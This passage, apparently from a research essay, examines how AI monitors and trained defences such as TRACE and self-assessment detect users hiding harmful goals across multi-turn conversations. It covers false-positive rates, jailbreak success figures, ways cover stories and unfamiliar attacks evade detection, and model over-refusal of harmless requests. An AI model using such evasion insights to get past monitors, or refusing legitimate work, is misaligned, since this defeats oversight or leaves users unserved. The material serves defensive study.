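| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | about 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | about 44% |

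Catching more of the harmful conversations barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught all 100 at a false-positive rate of 1%, one flag in 101 would be correct instead of one in 126. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share almost tenfold.

The classifier that read only three turns was correct in 64% of its flags, because deceptive conversations were common in its test data. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one flag in 1,200 would be correct.

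Some monitors can't reach a low false-positive rate even with a higher threshold. If a monitor gives its top score to 5% of harmless conversations, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 5%. Pramod and colleagues allowed a rate of 10% because it was the strictest common limit that most of their monitors could meet. When they tried a 2% limit with the three main monitors on Gemma and the two kinds of attack, five of the six combinations couldn't meet it. Anthropic's self-assessment does much better, with a false-positive rate of 1% reported by Zhang and colleagues, but at the hypothetical rate of misuse more than 99% of its flags would still be false.

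The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. If one conversation in 500 comes from somebody like the niece, and the monitor flags half of those, they add only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall rate. A monitor could therefore meet a 1% target while flagging half of such carers as suspected thieves.

### When harmless users explain themselves

*Useless but Safe?*, the April 2026 benchmark of queries that look harmful but have harmless purposes, tests what happens when a misread user tries to clear up the misunderstanding. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. Another language model wrote the follow-up messages according to a fixed plan. Some gave the harmless purpose, while others objected to the refusal, reworded the request or just said "okay".

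For each query, the researchers scored the replies against a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They removed any item that could help with misuse. A separate score from 1 to 5 measured how harmful each reply was, with 4 or more counting as harmful. The table shows results for four of the 14 models, in per cent.

| Model | Needs met, no explanation | Needs met, with explanation | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with explanation |
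|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4 | 57.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 | 65.0 |

Explanations made every model more helpful. Thirteen of the 14 models gave more of the useful information than they did when the user stated the purpose at the start, partly because a conversation contains several replies and the score counts useful information in any of them. Comparing conversations with and without an explanation is fairer, and it still shows a large benefit.

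The rise in harmful replies needs the same correction, since a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. Qwen3-Next's average harmfulness, measured by the worst reply in each conversation, rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without any explanation and to 3.9 with one, so most of the increase came from persistence rather than misplaced trust in the explanation. The trade-off between helpfulness and harm also varies widely between models. Claude Haiku gained about 21 percentage points in helpfulness from explanations, only slightly less than GPT-5.4, but its harmful replies rose much less.

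Explaining the purpose of a request worked better than challenging the refusal. An explanation raised the share of needs met in the next reply to 16.4 points above the model's average. Asking again with the harmless purpose built in raised it to 14.9 points above average, but increased harmfulness more than twice as much as an explanation did. Challenging the refusal lowered helpfulness and didn't make the replies any safer. *Useless but Safe?* also finds that models gave less information after a user said "okay" or "let me think", and interprets this as suspicion of users who hesitate. A simpler explanation is that "okay" isn't a request for information.

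Every explanation in this benchmark was true because the researchers wrote the purposes themselves. In real use, the thief can claim to be looking after an aunt as easily as the niece can, so the claim alone is weak evidence.

A user's stated purpose is more useful when the model compares it with the user's questions. In TRACE, Miah and colleagues prompt a model to consider whether a reasonable person with that purpose would ask these questions in this order. For example, someone taking over an aunt's affairs would probably ask about paying her bills and keeping records. If the user never does, and keeps returning to what the bank tells the family, the stated purpose fits the questions badly. This comparison can miss a careful liar, who can ask about the bills as well.

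A model can also use an explanation without believing it, by giving an answer that fits the explanation instead of granting the original request. The marketing student needs to know how parody accounts work and what makes a celebrity's style recognisable, and the checklist contains only that kind of information. A model can give it to anyone who claims to be a marketing student, because it is of little use to an impersonator. This approach fails when honest and dishonest users need the same information, as with powers of attorney.

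### Asking, answering in part and sending for review

Weaker evidence can justify a response that inconveniences an innocent user less. Suppose again that helping the thief is 50 times as bad as refusing an innocent user, so refusing makes sense when the probability that the user is a thief is above about 2%. Suppose also that an unnecessary question is a tenth as bad as an unnecessary refusal, and that asking would prevent the theft half the time. Asking is then better than answering once the probability exceeds 1 in 251, or about 0.4%. If each message has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, the model would reach that point after 21 messages instead of 30.

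This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a question stops half the thieves. If they all have a convincing answer ready, asking only delays them. A model that questions everybody about everything would also be tiresome, so asking becomes more of a burden the more often it happens.

A partial answer is useful when the dangerous part of a request can be separated from the rest, as with the safe completions that OpenAI trains. It can also help when misuse isn't the concern. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how the company's models should respond to people who mention self-harm, where a flat refusal could leave someone without help. For the niece, a partial answer might explain what a power of attorney permits and what duties it imposes, but leave out how closely banks watch the account. This would withhold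 the information the thief most wanted, with only a small loss to her.

Human review allows more careful judgement but takes time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, suggests that a monitor update its risk estimate with each turn and send the conversation for review once the evidence passes a set threshold. With the invented numbers above and a false-positive rate of 1%, a million conversations produce about 10,080 flags, 80 of them for harmful conversations. At five minutes each, reading the flagged conversations takes 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people.

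If the reviewers then confirmed 80% of the harmful cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, 64 harmful and about 100 innocent users would remain, so 39% of the confirmed cases would be correct, up from one in 126. That figure depends on the reviewers' mistakes being unrelated to the monitor's. Both read the same text, so the reviewers may well misjudge the same conversations as the monitor.

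Users who are blocked mid-conversation learn that something went wrong and can try again. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found that using self-assessment to block conversations in real time would only have reduced attackers' success from 79% to 54%. The company instead lets the conversation continue, groups the flags by organisation every night, and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. This can stop a large operation, but it is too late to stop a user who gets the answers they need in one conversation.

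### The privacy cost of tracking intent

Monitoring a whole conversation requires the provider to keep it. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* recommends retaining users' requests in order, since the order carries part of the meaning. An early-warning system has to do this for every user, because nobody knows early on which conversations will turn out to be harmful.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would read the conversations of about 125 innocent people for every harmful user they found. These would often be the most private conversations, since people ask chatbots about illness, money and family quarrels, and fraud and abuse involve the same subjects. Asking users to explain themselves would expose even more, since the niece may have to reveal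 her aunt's diagnosis to show that she isn't a thief.

凤凰网 describes self-assessment as covert surveillance, noting that users can't see the instruction that prompts it or the assessment that results. The same article says the system has caught, among other things, more than 100,000 serious violations related to child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Few people would object to monitoring that finds such a case, but it is harder to justify having strangers read thousands of innocent conversations to find one person who may be planning to rob an aunt.

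A provider could reduce the intrusion by deleting the text and keeping only a running risk score. But the monitor could then no longer reinterpret an early question in light of a later one, and a user who disputed a flag would have no record to cite.

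## Whether general capability is enough or intent inference must be trained

A provider that keeps and reads whole conversations needs a monitor accurate enough to justify the intrusion. It can wait for better general-purpose models or train a model to infer what users are trying to do. Larger models infer open goals better than smaller ones from the same family, which is a reason to wait. For hidden goals, it is harder to tell whether capability or training matters more, because the best systems combine a capable model with training for the task.

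### Self-assessment and model size

The strongest evidence for the capability view comes from Anthropic's self-assessment. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives its reason in one sentence. The check needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. According to 凤凰网, it adds less than 2%, while some separate monitors that reread everything use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

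Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The claim that detection improves with capability is based on a comparison of four models of different sizes. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest caught about 16% of the misuse and the largest 96%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 16 from the smallest model and 96 from the largest. The largest model's 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of conversations.

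A sixfold difference is strong evidence that size helps. In BELLS-O, however, the more capable models within a family did not detect more misuse. The results may differ because BELLS-O uses clear-cut single prompts, or because large models benefit more from training in self-assessment, which the models in BELLS-O had not received.

That training has two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reads Anthropic's full safety rules and writes example assessments, which Claude learns to reproduce. Claude learns only from the assessment at the end of each example, so it doesn't pick up bad habits from the harmful conversation before it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude earns rewards for six things:

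- using the required format
- flagging misuse correctly
- choosing the right category of harm
- choosing the right subcategory
- recording correctly whether it refused
- giving a priority score close to the stronger model's

None of the six rewards Claude for naming the user's goal. A model could learn to do well on all of them by recognising that a conversation resembles fraud, without working out what this user wants to do and to whom.

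Claude caught at least 80% to 90% of fraud even without examples of it in its training data, so the training probably taught it mainly how to report misuse. But fraud is only one type of harm, and users can hide their purpose when pursuing any type. To learn whether Claude also recognises concealment without special training, Anthropic would have to remove from the training data every conversation in which users hid their purpose, then test Claude on those conversations.

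### What the yardstick can miss

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well self-assessment detects misuse that the stronger classifier misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 60, missing the 40 in which users hide their goals best. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 60, or about 47. Anthropic would report 78% whether self-assessment missed the other 40 as well, and so detected 47% of all the misuse, or caught all of them and detected 87%.

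The false-positive rate has a similar weakness, because correctly flagging a conversation that the classifier missed would presumably count as a false alarm. Larger models may also do better partly because they more closely imitate the stronger model that wrote the training examples. If that model consistently misses something, Claude is likely to learn to miss it too.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. In September, according to 凤凰网, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to automate scams that begin by winning the victim's trust. But large operations are easier to find than a single thief, because Anthropic can combine flags from many conversations.

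### When the model has already believed the user

Another weakness of self-assessment is that a model misled during a conversation must then judge that conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that small moderation models may understand less but are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak has overcome the main model's training, it may affect the assessment too. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse over several messages, and fixed controls that no user can talk the model out of.

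The objection is strongest for jailbreaks that change how a model behaves. It is weaker for the thief, who tells a false story in ordinary language, because a separate monitor would read the same story and might also believe it. Self-assessment can help in this case because it makes the model consider misuse at least once, and models often recognise harm in requests they have just answered.

A model that has already helped a user may still be biased toward judging that the help was right. Researchers could measure this bias by giving the same transcripts to a fresh copy of the model, presented as someone else's conversations. If the copy flagged more of the harmful conversations at the same false-positive rate, the difference would show how much the original model's involvement had lowered its detection rate.

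Better judgement can't replace evidence missing from the conversation, but someone other than the user can sometimes supply that evidence. No administrator can vouch for the niece, but for authorised security testing, an administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying which systems the user may test. 凤凰网 reports that Claude then accepts work on those systems and still flags attacks on others.

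### Weighing two explanations before answering

TRACE, the defence that Miah and colleagues trained for conversations that escalate towards harm, does its assessment before the reply. This is more expensive than self-assessment, since it adds about 250 tokens of reasoning to each turn of an ordinary conversation and about 690 when the model declines, but it can change the answer. The user sees only the answer. The model works through four steps:

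1. It searches the whole conversation for eleven cues of manipulation, such as emotional pressure, claims of authority, and questions that gradually narrow towards something harmful. It has to say which messages contain each cue.
2. It makes the strongest case for a harmless purpose and the strongest case for a harmful one, then scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility. The scores are independent, so an ambiguous conversation can get a middling score on both.
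3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It takes the action that goes with that score, and writes its reply accordingly.

| Risk score | Conversation so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer fully |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, but credibly harmless | Answer fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, though an ordinary answer to the latest message would be safe | Answer in general terms |
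| 4 | Disguised request that a helpful answer could only meet with harmful content | Decline |
| 5 | Plainly harmful intent | Decline |

TRACE combines the separate-skill view with the output view, because the boundary between 2 and 3 depends on what the messages suggest about the user's purpose and the boundary between 3 and 4 depends on what the answer would contain. The thief would probably never get above a 3, because each question about powers of attorney has a safe answer. The model would keep helping but give less specific answers, which is sensible under uncertainty as long as general answers are not enough for the theft.

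### How the training works

Miah and colleagues drew the training data for TRACE from 300 harmful tasks in two public collections, using 180 for training and validation and keeping 120 for the final test. Five automated attack methods produced 4,000 conversations in which one model tried to get harmful help from another. The researchers added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that raised sensitive topics for harmless reasons. They divided each conversation into one example per user message, so the model had to judge the conversation up to that point without seeing what came later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessment used as the correct answer for each example.

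Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first learned to imitate these assessments and the replies that went with them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it produced eight responses to each example and received three rewards. The largest, with half the total weight, was for an action and a reply that suited the conversation. The risk score had a weight of 0.3 and the cues 0.2. If $d$ is the model's risk score minus the correct one, the reward for the score was

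$$R_{\text{risk}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if } d = 1 \\ -0.4 & \text{if } d = -1 \\ -1 & \text{if } |d| \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

Underestimating the risk by one level lowered the model's reward twice as much as overestimating it by one level. This encouraged caution, which the sensitive but harmless examples counteracted, because refusing to answer one also lowered the reward.

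### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Miah and colleagues tested the model with seven attack methods, two of them absent from its training. The attack success rate averaged 14.5% across all seven, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for STAIR, the best rival defence. STAIR trains a model to reason about safety but was designed for single requests. The table separates the five methods used in training from the two new ones. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that each model fully answered.

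| Per cent | Attack success, five methods in TRACE's training | Attack success, two new methods | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 |
| STAIR | 35.2 | 22.1 | 53.1 |
| TRACE, imitation only | 27.8 | 32.1 | 90.1 |
| TRACE, full training | 12.5 | 19.6 | 93.3 |

TRACE clearly learned something general, since it prevented 70% of the new attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 84% of the familiar ones. But its lead over STAIR shrank from 23 percentage points on the familiar methods to 2.5 on the new ones. Of the 120 test tasks, one new method succeeded on 24 against TRACE and 29 against STAIR, and the other succeeded on 23 and 24, respectively. Much of TRACE's safety advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the attack methods.

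TRACE's advantage in helpfulness is much more convincing. STAIR refused or only partly answered nearly half of the harmless prompts, while TRACE answered as many as the undefended model. Training by imitation alone cut the success rate of the new attacks by about half, but TRACE did better than STAIR against them only after reinforcement learning.

The harmless prompts in this test were single messages, so the 93.3% doesn't show how TRACE would treat someone like the niece, whose whole conversation resembles a harmful one. In a separate check, TRACE found almost no manipulation cues in harmless conversations. In attack conversations, it found at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. But the harmless conversations Miah and colleagues used for training were mostly about unsuspicious topics, and if those in the check were similar, they were easy to recognise as harmless.

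TRACE might also decline because it detects manipulation without inferring its purpose. A measure like the understanding rate would help to show whether this is the case. Detecting manipulation may be enough when a user tries to pressure a model into answering, but a user who calmly tells a false story and doesn't need to apply pressure could give few signs of manipulation.

The same training reduced attack success against Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the method isn't specific to Llama, though the two models are about the same size. The correct assessments came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, so the training may have transferred Sonnet's existing ability to a small model rather than creating a new one. Testing Sonnet with TRACE's instructions would help distinguish these possibilities.

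### Rewarding the right interpretation

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), a study of single prompts, comes closer to isolating the value of training a model to infer intent. People read 1,275 difficult prompts, wrote one sentence on what the user wanted, and said whether the request was harmful. Ferrao and colleagues chose the prompts with a classifier they had trained, keeping those it rated as neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Many were ambiguous or had a cover story.

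In their most successful method, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about a prompt, stated the user's intent and then labelled the prompt safe or harmful. Its reward was a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}} \times R_{\text{length}} \times R_{\text{intent}}$$

The model received no reward if its label was wrong. To earn the full reward, it also had to state an intent that another language model judged to match the human-written version, so a correct label reached for the wrong reason was not enough.

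For comparison, Ferrao and colleagues trained a second version with the same instructions and output format, but rewarded it only for the format and the label. The scores below are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average covers five benchmarks, three of which have their own columns.

| Classifier | Average | Adversarial prompts | Test of exaggerated caution | Real chatbot queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
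| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label reward | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.685 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label and intent rewards | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.676 |

A small model with targeted training did better on average than GPT-5.4 without that training, so such training can make up for a large difference in general capability. But about four fifths of Llama's improvement came from training that didn't reward inferring the intent correctly. Adding that reward raised the average by a further 0.018.

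That gain came mainly from the test of exaggerated caution and the real queries. On adversarial prompts, where inferring disguised intent should matter most, the intent reward slightly lowered the score, and untrained GPT-5.4 did better than either trained model. Understanding intent seems to have helped the classifier more with innocent users who sounded suspicious than with users hiding a harmful goal.

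The classifier's mistakes also show which steps training improved. A simpler version, trained only to imitate the human annotations, often failed to infer the intent behind disguised requests and labelled them safe because it had repeated the user's cover story. In other cases it correctly described a harmless intent but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because it reacted to alarming words instead of using the intent it had already inferred.

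Ferrao and colleagues also trained models to prefer the human-written intents to mistaken ones. The model they selected averaged 0.812, but ten runs with different sets of mistakes averaged 0.795, barely above the 0.792 the model scored before this training. The reward for intent therefore provides stronger evidence than this method that correcting misinterpretations helps.

None of these tests used whole conversations. A classifier that learns to detect harmful intent behind one cover story may still miss a goal that no single message reveals.

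### Training for risk that emerges gradually

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on a related problem, in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new policies and training that the company developed with mental-health experts to cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If a user has shown signs of distress or violent intent and later makes a request that looks ordinary, the model should take those signs into account and calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the user to support.

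OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others in long single conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. These percentages are hard to interpret because the company gives no starting figures. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 10% to 15%. The smaller improvement for harm to others might mean that users who intend it are harder to recognise, or that the model already did well, since a rise from 80% to 93% would be an improvement of about 16%.

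OpenAI attributes the improvement to its updates, but the tests don't distinguish a better understanding of earlier messages from a better response to risks the model had already detected. Many of the users in question also aren't hiding anything. People in distress may reveal it gradually because it is hard to talk about, and the model can detect the risk by keeping track of what they have said. Earlier messages from a thief who has planned what to reveal contain less evidence.

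### Separating capability, reasoning and training

Most of these results could have more than one cause. TRACE, for instance, trained a model on harmful conversations and gave it a structured way to reason about them. Attacks succeeded against it 14.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% and 44.4% for two other defences in the same test that trained on harmful conversations without such reasoning. The reasoning may explain the difference, but each defence also used different training conversations.

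Prompts can draw on a model's existing abilities without further training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends simple scaffolding, meaning extra prompts and checks around the model, for models that recognise harm but don't act on it. In the tests of TRACE, a prompt reminding Llama to behave responsibly reduced attack success from 74.9% to 44.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 93.0% to 61.1%. Ferrao and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama without the extra training, including ones that asked it to state the intent or think step by step, and even the best left it well below the trained versions. Such prompts may help larger models more.

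The effect of reasoning is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model, as Cisco did in its 2026 tests. In another such comparison, GPT-OSS-20B gave far more safe answers at high reasoning effort than at low effort when it had to piece together a harmful request. What a model reasons about matters as well as how much it reasons. STAIR used more than twice as many tokens as TRACE on ordinary conversations but about a third as many when it declined, so it seems to have refused without considering whether the user might have a good reason to ask.

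To vary model size, training and reasoning in one experiment, researchers could take a small and a large model from the same family and make three versions of each. One would get no extra training, one would be rewarded only for the correct verdict, and one would also be rewarded for naming the user's goal. They would test every version with reasoning on and off, using conversations in which users hide harmful goals and others in which innocent users ask for the same information. No published study seems to have compared all twelve combinations.

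The most useful experiment would measure how the benefit of intent training changes with model size. In the invented numbers below, the small model's results are the same in both cases, so an experiment with only small models couldn't tell the two cases apart.

| Share of hidden goals named correctly | Verdict training only | Verdict and intent training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
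| Large model, if capability is enough | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Large model, if intent inference needs training | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

If general capability is enough for a large model to infer hidden goals, a provider could rely on general progress and train the model only to report what it infers, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. Otherwise, even a large model would miss many hidden goals until its developers trained it to look for them.

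The test conversations should also use kinds of concealment that the models didn't encounter in training. TRACE's lead over its best rival nearly disappeared on unfamiliar attacks, and a gain from intent training could likewise come from recognising familiar methods if the test doesn't exclude them.
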